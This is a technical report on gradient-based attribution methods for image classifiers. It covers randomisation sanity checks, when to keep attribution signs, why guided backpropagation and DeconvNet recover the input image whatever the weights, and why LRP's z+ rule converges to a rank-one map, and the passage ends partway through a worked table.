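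*Playing the Network Backward* separates the product of the weights along a path into a size, the product of their absolute values, and a sign, which is positive if the path contains an even number of negative weights and negative if it contains an odd number. Reversing the sign of one weight reverses the sign of every path through it but does not change the sizes of those paths. A cascade randomises the output weights first, so from that step on each path's sign is equally likely to be positive or negative. Gradient × Input also multiplies every path from a given pixel by that pixel's brightness, which randomising the weights cannot change, so bright pixels tend to keep large scores.

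IG behaves similarly. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number doesn't switch any unit on or off, so the gradient is constant along the path from a black baseline, and IG equals Gradient × Input. Biases can make the two differ, but in *Sanity Checks* their correlation curves coincided on the fully connected MNIST network.

### Edges from an untrained filter

The plain gradient can show edges even though it isn't multiplied by the image. In a one-layer convolutional network, each pixel's derivative depends on which nearby units are on.

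The earlier row of pixels, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, shows how much of this depends on the weights. The table compares the earlier filter with two others and adds an output weight, which multiplies the sum of the ReLU outputs.

| Filter | Output weight | Gradient along the row |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the pixel and its left neighbour, subtracts the right | 1 | 1, 0, 0, 2, 1, 1 |
| The same filter with all signs reversed | 1 | 0, −1, −1, 1, 0, 0 |
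| The same filter with all signs reversed | −1 | 0, 1, 1, −1, 0, 0 |
| Adds the pixel and its right neighbour, subtracts the left | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |

With the reversed filter, only the unit centred on the last 1 is on, where the sum is 5 − 1 − 1 = 3. The gradient is therefore zero except at the three pixels that unit covers. Changing the output weight from 1 to −1 reverses the gradient's signs, but an unsigned map shows the same edge in both cases.

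The last filter misses the edge because none of its units turns off where the brightness rises. It would react to a fall in brightness instead. So not every filter reveals every edge, but a layer with many random filters will usually include some whose units switch at a sharp edge, even without training. Adebayo and colleagues derived the result for only one layer, and suggested that a similar principle might apply to deeper networks.

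### Noise-like gradients in deep networks

The random-vector argument treats the gradient of a randomised network as noise. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, had already found that this describes the gradients of deep ReLU networks with random weights well. They wanted to know why very deep networks are hard to train, and began with networks that take one number as input, output one number, and have 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer. They computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually with the input, but with 24 it looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

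We can see why by counting paths. Suppose each layer has N units, and the weights are independent with mean zero and variance 2/N, a common starting point for training ReLU networks. The contributions of different paths are then uncorrelated, so the variance of the gradient is the number of active paths multiplied by the variance of one path's contribution. If half the units in each layer are on, a network with L layers has (N/2)ᴸ active paths, and the variance is

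(N/2)ᴸ × (2/N)ᴸ = 1

Only paths that are active for both inputs contribute to the covariance between the gradients at two different inputs. If a quarter of the units in each layer are on for both, the covariance is

(N/4)ᴸ × (2/N)ᴸ = 1/2ᴸ

The correlation therefore halves with every layer, and after 24 layers it is about one 17-millionth. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output, slow this decline considerably. For a 100-layer network with skip connections, normalisation and suitable scaling, the theory predicts a correlation of about 0.7. Balduzzi and colleagues also tested convolutional networks on small photographs, and the structure in the gradients again disappeared with depth much faster without skip connections.

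This supports Sundararajan and Taly's assumption only indirectly. Balduzzi and colleagues compared the gradients of one network at different inputs, whereas a randomisation test compares two networks at the same input. Their theory also covers only networks with random weights, and they expect the noise to decrease during training. But Binder and colleagues argue that the noise carries over to Gradient × Input and, to a lesser degree, to IG and SmoothGrad, which average gradients. If the signs vary erratically from pixel to pixel, an unsigned product of gradient and image looks like a speckled copy of the image. Noise can also push a signed correlation towards zero, so a low correlation doesn't prove that a map reflects what the network has learned.

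### Signed and unsigned comparisons in recent work

Researchers have no standard way of comparing maps. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports "absolute" rank and Pearson correlations for HiT, a transformer that classifies images. If "absolute" refers to the absolute value of the correlation itself, a map with every sign flipped would score the same as an identical one. *Playing the Network Backward* compares the sizes of the scores, while *Hidden Monotonicity* keeps the signs.

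Keeping the signs does not make every method pass: the near-perfect Spearman correlation that *Hidden Monotonicity* found for SplitLRP was a signed one.

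## What does the sign of an attribution tell, and should it be kept?

The sign of an attribution means different things for different methods. In a plain gradient, a positive sign means a small increase in the feature would raise the output. In Integrated Gradients (IG), it means the feature's change from its baseline value to its actual value contributed to an increase in the output. Gradient × Input estimates the same kind of contribution as IG with a zero baseline, but uses only the slope at the actual input.

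Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients can give opposite signs even for a function of one variable. Take f(x) = x(3 − x) at x = 2, where the output is 2. The slope is 3 − 2x = −1, so a small increase in x would lower the output, and Gradient × Input is 2 × (−1) = −2. But as x goes from 0 to 2, the slope falls steadily from 3 to −1, with an average of 1, so Integrated Gradients from a baseline of zero is 2 × 1 = +2.

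The curve peaks at x = 1.5, so at x = 2 the output is falling but still higher than at zero. The gradient is negative because it reflects the local fall, while IG from a baseline of zero is positive because it reflects the overall rise. Gradient × Input has the wrong sign for the overall rise because it extends the slope at x = 2 back to zero, which would make f(0) equal to 4 instead of 0. IG's sign depends on the baseline, though. From a baseline of 1.5, where the output is 2.25, IG at x = 2 is −0.25.

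The sign also depends on which output we explain. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) shows that a feature can raise the logit of a class and still lower its probability, if it raises the logits of other classes more. Suppose "dog" and "wolf" each have a probability of ½, and brightening a patch of fur raises the dog logit at a rate of 1 and the wolf logit at a rate of 3. The derivative of the dog probability is then ½ × (1 − 2) = −½, so the patch is positive in a map of the dog logit but negative in a map of the dog probability. Adding the same function of the input to every logit can also change the signs in a logit map without changing any probability.

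### Lighter or darker than the background

The usual reason for dropping signs comes from photographs. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer maps on ImageNet. On MNIST, where the digits are always white, they thought the signs were useful because a positive gradient indicates evidence for the class. They suggested that in photographs the sign depends on context. For example, the gradient for a ball would be negative if the ball is dark on a bright background and positive if it is white on a dark one.

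A toy ball detector shows the problem. It outputs |b − g|, the absolute difference in brightness between the ball, b, and the background, g. Two ReLU units are enough to compute this.

| Picture | b, g | Output | Gradient for b, g | IG from black for b, g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White ball, dark background | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.7 | 1, −1 | 0.9, −0.2 |
| Dark ball, bright background | 0.1, 0.8 | 0.7 | −1, 1 | −0.1, 0.8 |

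The detector gives both pictures the same score, but every sign in the gradient flips between them. The signs are accurate, since making the dark ball darker would increase the contrast. They mislead only if we take a minus sign to mean evidence against a ball. IG from a black baseline doesn't solve this, because it gives the dark ball a negative attribution and nearly all the credit to the background.

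Researchers disagree about what a negative gradient means in an image. *Guided AbsoluteGrad* (2024) sorts their views into three groups. The first is that negative values come from inactive neurons or belong to other classes, so guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM discard them. The second is that their meaning depends on the data. The third is that negative gradients also mark the features of the target class. *Guided AbsoluteGrad* adopts this third view and scores pixels by magnitude.

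Cai and colleagues found some support for this view in a test called ROAR (remove and retrain). ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels from every image and retrains the network on what is left. A large drop in accuracy is taken as a sign of a good explanation. But pixels with strongly negative scores stay in the images, and they can reveal the class. Suppose a network treats whiskers as evidence for "cat" and against "dog", although dogs have them too. ROAR removes the whiskers from the cat pictures, where their scores are positive, but leaves them in the dog pictures, so the retrained network can learn that whiskers mean "dog".

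When Cai and colleagues removed 90 per cent of the pixels by absolute IG score instead, accuracy was 6 per cent lower than after random removal. So the size of a score is the better guide to whether a pixel carries any information about the class. The signs were also informative, since keeping the 10 per cent of pixels with the highest signed scores gave an accuracy more than 20 per cent higher than removing the top 90 per cent.

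### A sign that depends on the length of the path

Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, make a more general case against signs. They describe many methods as averages of gradients over altered copies of the input. The perturbation level, σ, controls how far the copies are from the original. For IG, σ is the fraction of the path that the average covers, starting from the input and moving towards the baseline. They prove that the sign of the average can change with σ.

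The function x(3 − x) shows how this happens. At x = 2 with a baseline of zero, the average slope over a fraction σ of the path is

−1 + 2σ

This is negative when σ is below ½, zero at ½, and positive above it. Ordinary IG uses σ = 1.

The proof represents the model as a sum of waves and, for simplicity, gives each pixel a wave of a single frequency. As σ grows, the average covers more of the wave's rises and falls, so the average's sign can change even though the wave stays the same. Mehrpanah and colleagues conclude that a negative sign doesn't necessarily reflect a negative contribution. They add that the average must pass through zero when it changes sign, so at some values of σ a pixel that matters gets a score of zero. They therefore prefer to square the gradients before averaging them. At σ = ½ in the example, the slopes average zero but their squares average ⅓.

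I think this is a better argument for stating the baseline than for dropping the sign. Covering only part of the path amounts to choosing a nearer baseline. With σ = ¼ the path ends at 1.5, and with σ = 1 it ends at 0. The output at x = 2 is lower than at 1.5 and higher than at 0, so each sign is correct for its baseline.

Mehrpanah and colleagues also tested squared gradients by deleting pixels in order of their scores and measuring the model's confidence, where lower is better. On ImageNet, squaring lowered confidence from 0.179 to 0.157 for SmoothGrad, and from 0.182 to 0.168 for IG without the final multiplication by the input. These gains are modest, and they are hard to interpret because the researchers reversed the signed gradients before ranking them, which put the most negative pixels first.

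Squaring the gradient doesn't prevent all cancellation. Cai and colleagues give the example (x₁ − x₂)², for which IG at (1, 1) from a baseline of (0, 0) assigns zero to both features, although the function depends on both. The two inputs are equal all along the straight path, so the gradient is zero at every point, and so is its square. Adding noise to the points on the path helps, because it makes the two inputs differ.

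### What absolute values lose

Taking absolute values merges evidence for a class with evidence against it, so Ancona and colleagues left Simonyan and colleagues' saliency maps out of their comparison of methods. *A matter of attitude* (2023) suggests drawing two maps, one of the pixels that would raise the score if brighter and one of those that would raise it if darker. This works well for the ball detector, because the white ball appears in the first map and the dark ball in the second, and neither map mixes the ball with its background.

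The signs matter more when each feature has a fixed meaning, as in lending. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) audits a system in which a language model writes explanations of credit-risk predictions. The language model needs the sign of an attribution to write that an applicant's income raised the risk, but the system gives it only the average sizes of the attributions. The missing signs would have been hard to guess. The prediction was more sensitive to income than to any other input, yet the attribution for income had its more common sign in only 53 per cent of cases. The attribution for the loan's size relative to income was more consistent, with the same sign in 79 per cent of cases.

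An attribution's sign can be correct even if it changes from one input to another. In this credit model, income raises the risk when the loan is large and lowers it otherwise, so a single sign for all applicants would be wrong. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), a study of features found inside a language model, sensibly reports both the average signed score over 2,000 examples and the share of examples with the majority sign. The average alone could be close to zero either because a feature never matters or because its positive and negative effects cancel out.

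Taking absolute values also changes what an average of gradients means. As Sarpong and Commey noted, SmoothGrad is the exact gradient of a smoothed model only if the gradients it averages keep their signs.

For example, suppose the model is x(3 − x) and the noise adds 1 or −1 to x with equal probability. At x = 2, the noisy inputs are 1 and 3, where the slopes are 1 and −3, with an average of −1. The smoothed model is x(3 − x) − 1, and its slope at x = 2 is also −1. The absolute slopes average 2, which is twice the size of the smoothed model's slope. For an unsigned map of the smoothed model, we should average the slopes before taking absolute values.

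### One method with and without the gradient's sign

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, tested the effect of signs by adding them to a method that otherwise stayed the same. Their method, ERIG, moves from the baseline to the input in small steps, as IG does. If the output changes by δₖ at step k, ERIG divides this change among the features using the weights

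wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

where gᵢ is the gradient for feature i at that step. It then adds up each feature's shares, wᵢδₖ, over all the steps. The weights are positive and add up to 1. A small τ gives most of the change to the features with the largest gradients, and a large τ spreads it more evenly. Myana and colleagues found that τ = 3 worked well on several networks.

Squaring removes the gradient's sign, but a feature's ERIG score can still be negative if its weights are large at steps where the output falls. The signed variant multiplies each weight by the sign of gᵢ.

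Suppose two features each rise by one unit in a step and have gradients of 1 and −2, so the output falls by 1. IG attributes 1 and −2 to them. With τ = 3 the weights are 0.27 and 0.73, so ERIG attributes −0.27 and −0.73. The signed variant multiplies these weights by the gradient's sign and the negative change in output, which gives −0.27 and +0.73. Both signs are the reverse of IG's. For features that rise along the path, the signed variant's signs match IG's only at steps where the output rises. So we can't simply read the variant's scores as evidence for and against the class.

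Myana and colleagues compared the two versions on six image networks. The table gives the range of results across the networks.

| Measure | ERIG | Signed variant | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the object | 0.11–0.16 | 0.18–0.25 | Higher |
| Pixel accuracy | 0.60–0.71 | 0.49–0.53 | Higher |
| Insertion | 0.41–0.73 | 0.31–0.44 | Higher |
| Deletion | 0.33–0.56 | 0.70–0.80 | Lower |

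Overlap is the area the map's highlighted region shares with the object, divided by the total area they cover together. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels the map correctly places on or off the object. The insertion test reveals pixels from the highest score to the lowest, the deletion test removes them in the same order, and both track the model's confidence.

The signed variant had the better overlap on all six networks, and ERIG had the better score on each of the other three measures. Pixel accuracy shouldn't count for much, since most pixels are background, which an almost empty map labels correctly. On ViT-Base, a related method, IDGI, had an overlap below 0.01 but a pixel accuracy of 0.70, almost the same as ERIG's.

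The insertion and deletion results are more serious, and Myana and colleagues explain them by cancellation. Pixels on the object tend to affect the output in a consistent direction along the path, so their signed shares add up. The effects of background pixels change direction more often, so their shares cancel, and the map fits the object better. But the output may still depend on those background pixels at the actual input, which the insertion and deletion tests detect. The order of the pixels may also contribute, because ranking them from highest to lowest puts strongly negative pixels last, as in ROAR.

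The signed maps were also less stable. When the input changed slightly, their largest shift was between 2 and about 200 times ERIG's, depending on the network. A tiny change to the input can flip the sign of a gradient close to zero, and the signed variant then reverses the whole weight.

### Signs that hold whatever the magnitudes

Some signs depend only on the signs of the numbers in a calculation, not on their sizes. Atkey and Perera (2025), in *Data Provenance as Automatic Differentiation*, find them by running the backward pass with the symbols +, −, 0 and ? (unknown) in place of numbers. Products follow the usual rules, so + times − is −. The sum of + and − is ?, because its sign depends on which number is larger in magnitude.

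Their example gives a score to a 3 × 3 grid of numbers, which they label x₁ to x₉ row by row:

score = x₅ − (x₁ + x₃ + x₇ + x₉) + x₄x₆ − x₅x₂

For the grid with rows (1, 2, 1), (3, 5, 4) and (1, 7, 1), the score is 3, and the signs are

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| − | − | − |
| + | ? | + |
| − | 0 | − |

The derivative for the centre cell is 1 − x₂, which is −1 when x₂ = 2, so an ordinary signed map would show a minus there. If x₂ were 0.5, the derivative would be +0.5. The question mark means that the sign depends on the size of x₂. The other signs hold for any positive numbers in the grid.

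For x(3 − x), the same calculation gives "?", a warning that the signs of the terms don't determine the sign of the slope. The slope is (3 − x) − x, which at x = 2 is a positive number minus a positive number.

We can also apply the rules to the weights of a network. In the two-unit network from the start of this report, both paths from x₁ to the output have positive weights, so the gradient of 5 for x₁ has a secure plus sign. The gradient of 3 for x₂ is the sum of 4 and −1, so its sign is ?, and making the negative weight large enough would make the gradient negative. In a large network, most pixels probably have active paths of both signs, so a map made this way would be almost all question marks. The method is more useful for small models and for programs whose formulas people can read.

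### Choosing signed or unsigned scores

To see how a small change to an input would affect a decision, we need the signed gradient of the output that determines the decision. To explain why an output differs from a reference case, we need signed contributions and a stated baseline. To make a claim about a feature's effect in general, we also need the share of cases in which the sign holds.

Absolute or squared gradients work for finding the pixels a classifier responds to, especially when objects can be lighter or darker than their backgrounds. They are not enough for checking whether two models differ, because unsigned maps can hide a change in almost every sign, as the 2018 dispute over randomised networks showed. Storing the signed scores is safest, since we can take absolute values later but can't recover discarded signs.

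## Why does guided backpropagation redraw the image whatever the weights are?

Guided backpropagation and an older method, DeconvNet, remove negative values at every ReLU unit during the backward pass. This changes the map much more than taking absolute values of the finished map, which only removes the signs. In a network with random weights, guided backpropagation returns a rough copy of the input image. In a trained network, it returns the parts of the image that get through the convolutional layers, and these are almost the same for every class.

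### Three rules for a ReLU unit

Suppose a ReLU unit receives the sum y in the forward pass and the value R from the layer above in the backward pass. Each method has its own rule for the value T that the unit passes down. In the table, [y > 0] is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off.

| Method | Rule | On, R = 3 | On, R = −3 | Off, R = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | T = [y > 0] × R | 3 | −3 | 0 |
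| DeconvNet | T = max(R, 0) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Guided backpropagation | T = [y > 0] × max(R, 0) | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Only the first rule follows from the chain rule. Simonyan and colleagues showed that DeconvNet is equivalent to backpropagation except at the ReLU units, so any difference between its maps and gradient maps comes from those units.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, designed DeconvNet to reconstruct the pattern in an image that had activated a chosen unit, rather than to compute a gradient. They did this by running the network in reverse. The outputs of a ReLU layer are never negative, so they made the reconstruction of each layer non-negative too.

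Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, tried DeconvNet on a network without max-pooling and got no sharp, recognisable structure from the higher layers. They fixed this with guided backpropagation, which combines DeconvNet's rule with the gradient's. They wanted to exclude units with negative backward values, because those units lower the output being visualised. They acknowledged that neither DeconvNet nor guided backpropagation computes a true gradient.

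In the earlier two-unit network, f = 2h₁ − h₂ has the gradient (−1, 5) at the input (2, 1). Guided backpropagation discards the −1 that comes back to h₂ and keeps only the paths through h₁, which gives (2, 4). The map would be the same if the output weight of h₂ were −1,000. The output weights still matter a great deal in a network this small, though. With f = −2h₁ + h₂, the method keeps only the paths through h₂, and the map is (3, −1). The map becomes insensitive to the output weights only when there are many units.

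### How random filters add up to the image

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) analyses a network with three layers: the input image, a convolutional layer of N filters with ReLU units, and an output layer. Every weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation c.

Let yⱼ be the jth patch of the image, written as a list of p numbers, and let wᵢ be the ith filter. Let vᵢⱼ be the weight that leads from filter i at patch j to the chosen logit. Each method computes a total for every patch:

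Plain gradient: Σᵢ vᵢⱼ × [wᵢ·yⱼ > 0] × wᵢ

DeconvNet: Σᵢ max(vᵢⱼ, 0) × wᵢ

Guided backpropagation: Σᵢ max(vᵢⱼ, 0) × [wᵢ·yⱼ > 0] × wᵢ

It then puts the totals back in their places in the image and adds them where the patches overlap.

With many filters, each total is close to N times the expected value of one term. The output weights are independent of the filters, so this expected value is the product of the expected values of the output-weight factor and the filter factor.

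For the plain gradient, the output weights average zero, so only random variation remains and the map is noise. Clipping these weights at zero gives them a positive average of c/√(2π), or about 0.4c. DeconvNet clips them, but it uses every filter, whether or not the filter's unit is on. These filters average zero, so its map is also noise.

In guided backpropagation neither average is zero. A unit is on when its filter points to the same side as the patch, so that w·y > 0. We can split such a filter into a part along the patch's direction and a part at right angles to it. The condition puts no restriction on the second part, which averages zero. The part along the patch has to be positive, and if we count filters that are off as zero, it averages c/√(2π). So

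average of [w·y > 0] × w = c/√(2π) × y/‖y‖

where ‖y‖ is the length of the patch, the square root of the sum of its squared values. Multiplying the two averages gives a total for patch j of about

N × c²/(2π) × yⱼ/‖yⱼ‖

No individual weight appears in this expression, and neither does the class.

The effect appears even with a patch of two pixels. In this example, the patch is (1, 0), and eight filters of length 1 are spaced evenly around a circle, at 22.5°, 67.5° and so on from the patch's direction. The four filters within 90° of the patch are on. The output weights for class A are 1 for the filters at 22.5°, 157.5°, 247.5° and 292.5°, and −1 for the others. Class B has the opposite weights.

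| Method | Map for class A | Map for class B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (0, −1.08) | (0, 1.08) |
| DeconvNet | (0, −1.08) | (0, 1.08) |
| Guided backpropagation | (1.31, −0.54) | (1.31, 0.54) |

The plain gradient and DeconvNet give maps at right angles to the patch, and these maps reverse when the class changes. The guided backpropagation maps for the two classes both point within 22.5° of the patch. Each class selects a different half of the active filters, but any large random selection has about the same average. With more filters, both maps would move closer to the patch's direction.

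The recovery is approximate even with unlimited filters, because the formula contains yⱼ/‖yⱼ‖ rather than yⱼ, so every recovered patch has the same length. Nie and colleagues conclude that the result is a copy of the image by assuming that all the original patches had the same length, which isn't true of a photograph with bright and dark areas.

If we divide the earlier row of pixels, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, into overlapping patches of three and add up the normalised patches, we get 1.7, 1.3, 0.9, 2.2, 1.9, 1.7. The two flat regions end up equally bright, although one was five times as bright as the other, and only the edge stands out. This may be partly why guided backpropagation maps look so much like edge drawings.

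### Small filters, max-pooling and depth

The parts of the filters at right angles to the patch cancel only on average, so a small number of filters leaves a noisy copy. Larger filters make this worse because they have more directions in which to differ from the patch. According to Nie and colleagues, reducing the error to ε takes at most about p/ε² filters, where p is the number of weights in each filter, leaving aside some smaller factors. A 3 × 3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights, so an error of 0.1 takes a few thousand filters at most. In a fully connected layer, every unit has a weight for each value in the whole image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the same formula gives about 15 million units for the same error.

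Nie and colleagues tested this with a photograph of a tabby cat. A random convolutional network with 256 filters of 7 × 7 produced a recognisable cat under guided backpropagation and noise under the other two methods. A random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units produced noise under all three. They then shrank the image to 64 × 64 pixels and used 70,000 hidden units, but the fully connected network's copy was still worse than that of a convolutional network with 64 filters. Overlap between patches probably helps the convolutional network, because each pixel belongs to several patches and adding up their contributions averages out more of the noise.

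Max-pooling makes DeconvNet behave like guided backpropagation. A max-pooling layer divides each feature map into small windows and passes on only the largest value in each. The backward pass returns each value to the position of that maximum, which Zeiler and Fergus call a switch. The maximum nearly always comes from a unit that is on, because any positive output is larger than zero. The switches therefore have much the same effect as the [y > 0] mask that DeconvNet leaves out, and the filters that take part again average to the direction of the patch. When Nie and colleagues added max-pooling to their random network, the DeconvNet map changed from noise to a recognisable cat.

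The substitution is imperfect because the switch picks one unit even when every unit in a window is off, and drops all but one when several are on. Nie and colleagues suggest that this causes the odd textures in DeconvNet maps. DeconvNet's reliance on switches also explains why Springenberg and colleagues had trouble with it, since their network had none.

In this theory, depth changes little because the values propagated back to the first hidden layer of a deep random network are still approximately independent and normal with mean zero, like the output weights in the small network. In a random VGG-16, guided backpropagation and DeconvNet both reproduced the cat in fine detail, while the gradient was noise. Results for ResNet-50, which has skip connections, were similar apart from some grid-like texture.

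The weights don't have to be normally distributed either. In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) prove the one-layer result for any random weights that favour no direction over another. They tested it on VGG-16 by measuring the cosine similarity between map and image. Weights drawn from a ring, which favour no direction, gave about the same similarity as normally distributed weights. The similarity was much lower when each weight was drawn separately from between −1 and 1, which favours some directions.

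### What training changes

Trained filters are not spread evenly in all directions, so the theorem does not cover them directly. The first convolutional layer of an image network mostly learns to detect edges. A patch of plain sky may activate few or none of its units, in which case guided backpropagation passes little or no signal back to that patch. Later convolutional layers remove more patches in the same way. Nie and colleagues therefore describe the map of a trained network as a partial recovery of the image. When they compared it with the output of a simple edge detector, the two looked alike at first glance, but guided backpropagation had also removed some of the background.

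This filtering happens for every class. To explain why the later layers don't restore the difference between classes, Nie and colleagues compared two units in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16 and found that the histograms of their incoming weights were nearly identical. They infer that the backward pass gives almost the same map, F(x), from every unit in the layer. Guided backpropagation combines these maps with non-negative weights, so the result would also be close to F(x), up to scale.

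The histograms alone don't justify the inference, because two lists of weights can have identical histograms and point in unrelated directions, as two independent random lists do. The inference does hold if the weights in that layer behave like random draws, because each unit then selects a large random set of the signals below it, and these sets have similar averages. Whether the weights behave this way in a trained network is an empirical question, and the evidence comes from comparing maps for different classes.

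### Nearly the same map for every class

For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, Nie and colleagues measured the distance between the maps for two randomly chosen classes. In both a random and a trained VGG-16, the average distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet. Sixt and colleagues compared maps for the correct class with maps for a random class on 200 images. For guided backpropagation and the other modified backpropagation methods that failed their randomisation test, the SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1.

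A small distance between maps is strong evidence against guided backpropagation, but a large one is only weak evidence for the gradient. The gradient maps of the random VGG-16 were also far apart, as two unrelated pictures of noise would be, even though that network could not distinguish between classes.

Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it still looked like a panda, but VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The guided backpropagation and DeconvNet maps hardly changed, although a map that explained the classification should have changed with it. The gradient map changed considerably, but the new class may not have been the only cause, because gradients can differ sharply between two images that look identical.

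Mahendran and Vedaldi had already found this lack of selectivity in *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016). They studied DeconvNet, the plain gradient and a combination of the two called DeSaliNet, which *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) identifies as guided backpropagation under another name. They ran a photograph through AlexNet and recorded which units were on and which positions the max-pooling layers had selected. Keeping this record fixed, they started the backward pass from the most active unit of a layer, from another unit chosen at random, and from a random positive mixture of all the units. The maps barely differed, especially for the deepest layers.

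Mahendran and Vedaldi compared the record of masks and switches to the phase of a Fourier transform, which represents an image as a sum of waves. Each wave's phase determines where its peaks fall. If we keep an image's phases but replace the strengths of the waves with random numbers, the edges are still recognisable.

Mahendran and Vedaldi judged a few pictures by eye and found that the plain gradient also hardly depended on the chosen unit, whereas Nie and colleagues measured distances and found it very sensitive to the class. Both could be right, because changing the output weights changes the signs of a gradient much more than the sizes, so the bright areas of the map can stay in place while its values change completely.

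A map that does not depend on the class can still help locate objects. Mahendran and Vedaldi used their maps to outline the main object in 4,276 photographs, although fewer than half of the object categories were among those the networks had learned. With AlexNet, the outlines from guided backpropagation overlapped the true ones by 56 per cent, and those from the plain gradient by 57 per cent. DeconvNet reached 48 per cent, hardly more than the 46 per cent Mahendran and Vedaldi got by starting from the same fixed blob in every picture. The forward masks, which DeconvNet lacks, seem to carry much of the information about where the object is. Guided backpropagation's ability to locate objects also fits with its good scores in tests that cover up the highest-scoring pixels.

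### Which layers' weights matter

To find out which layers were responsible, Nie and colleagues built versions of VGG-16 with trained weights in only some layers. In the first set, they loaded the trained weights up to a certain layer and left the later layers random. As they loaded more convolutional layers, guided backpropagation removed more of the background. Once the trained weights reached the last block of convolutional layers, the map was almost the same as the fully trained network's, even though the fully connected layers were still random.

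In the second set, they loaded all the trained weights except those of a single layer, and found that the weights of earlier convolutional layers mattered more. The map was blurry when the first convolutional layer was random. It was sharp but kept much of the background when the random layer was in the third block, and it was sharp and had lost the background as usual when the random layer was in the fifth.

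In VGG-16, then, guided backpropagation barely depends on the weights of the fully connected layers but does depend on those of the early convolutional layers, which agrees with the corrected 2018 results. The map from a completely random network still looks like the input because random early filters let nearly everything through, whereas trained ones let through mainly edges and objects.

The effect on the map depends on how the weights are changed as well as on which layer they are in. Zheng and colleagues compared randomising the later weights of VGG-16 with setting most of them to zero. In a fully connected layer they kept the connections from only 0.25 per cent of the incoming units, and in the convolutional layers only the first row and column of each filter. Zeroing removed much of the map's content, whereas randomising left it largely intact. This follows from the averaging argument,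 which requires many varied weights but no particular values. The later layers therefore do affect the map, but replacing one well-spread set of weights with another makes little difference to it.

Nie and colleagues conclude that guided backpropagation is in principle unrelated to the network's decisions. Zheng and colleagues object that its maps show the information from the input that the network uses to decide. The experiments with partly trained networks fit a position between these. The layers that determine the class can't use what the convolutional layers have removed, so the map does reveal something about the basis of the decision. But it reveals almost nothing about why the network chose one class over another, which is what people usually want from an explanation of a classifier.

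Researchers still use the method for that purpose. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025) applies guided backpropagation to a network that classifies recordings of the heart's electrical activity, and computes a separate map for each class's logit. The experiments on photographs don't settle how the method behaves on such signals, but an easy check is to compute the maps for two classes from the same recording and see whether they differ.

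## Why do rules that pass back only positive scores lose the last layers?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, explains a prediction by dividing the value of the chosen logit among the units of the layer below, then dividing each unit's score among the units below it, and so on down to the pixels. A widely used version, the z+ rule, counts only positive contributions. Like guided backpropagation, it produces maps that barely depend on the last layers' weights, but for a different reason, which doesn't require any of the weights to be random.

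### Sharing out a score

If unit i has the value aᵢ and a weight wᵢⱼ leads from it to unit j, its contribution to unit j is aᵢwᵢⱼ. Write [u]⁺ for u when u is positive and zero otherwise. The z+ rule gives unit i the score

Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( [aᵢwᵢⱼ]⁺ / Σₖ [aₖwₖⱼ]⁺ ) × Rⱼ

Suppose a unit receives contributions of 4, 1 and −2, so its value is 3, and a score of 3 reaches it from above. The z+ rule passes down 2.4, 0.6 and 0. The plain LRP rule divides by the full sum and passes down 4, 1 and −2. The αβ rule multiplies the positive shares by α and the negative ones by −β, with α − β = 1. With α = 2 and β = 1, it passes down 4.8, 1.2 and −3. All three sets of scores add up to 3.

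Each of these steps multiplies the scores by a matrix of shares. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) calls a rule relevance-conserving if every column of these matrices adds up to 1. Under the z+ rule, the entries are also never negative, so we can read each column as a list of probabilities. A walker starts at the logit and moves down one layer at a time, picking each next unit with a probability equal to its share. The map gives the probability of each final position, multiplied by the value of the logit. Excitation Backprop, which *Playing the Network Backward* identifies with the z+ rule, was based on this random walk. The last layers can affect the map only if the walker's final position depends on where it was near the top.

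### The rank-one theorem

Sixt and colleagues proved that this dependence fades. Their theorem concerns a sequence of non-negative matrices A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, which have bounded size, have no column of zeros, and approach a limit. If the limit has no column of zeros and no two orthogonal columns, the product A₁A₂A₃⋯ converges to a matrix of rank one, cγᵀ. Every column of such a matrix is a multiple of the same vector c. Multiplying it by any vector v gives

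cγᵀv = (γ·v) c

and since γ·v is a single number, v can change the size and the sign of the result but not its pattern.

Two non-negative columns are orthogonal only if they are never both non-zero in the same row, which here means that the two units share no positively contributing input. The identity matrix is the simplest case the theorem excludes, since multiplying by it changes nothing.

The core of the proof is geometric. The columns of the first matrix span a cone. Each column of the next product is a sum of those columns with non-negative weights, so it lies inside the cone, and the widest angle between columns cannot grow. The excluded cases are those in which this angle could stop shrinking before it reached zero.

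Repeated multiplication by the matrix A with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) shows how quickly this can happen.

| Matrix | Columns | Cosine between them |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) and (1, 2) | 0.80 |
| A² | (5, 4) and (4, 5) | 0.976 |
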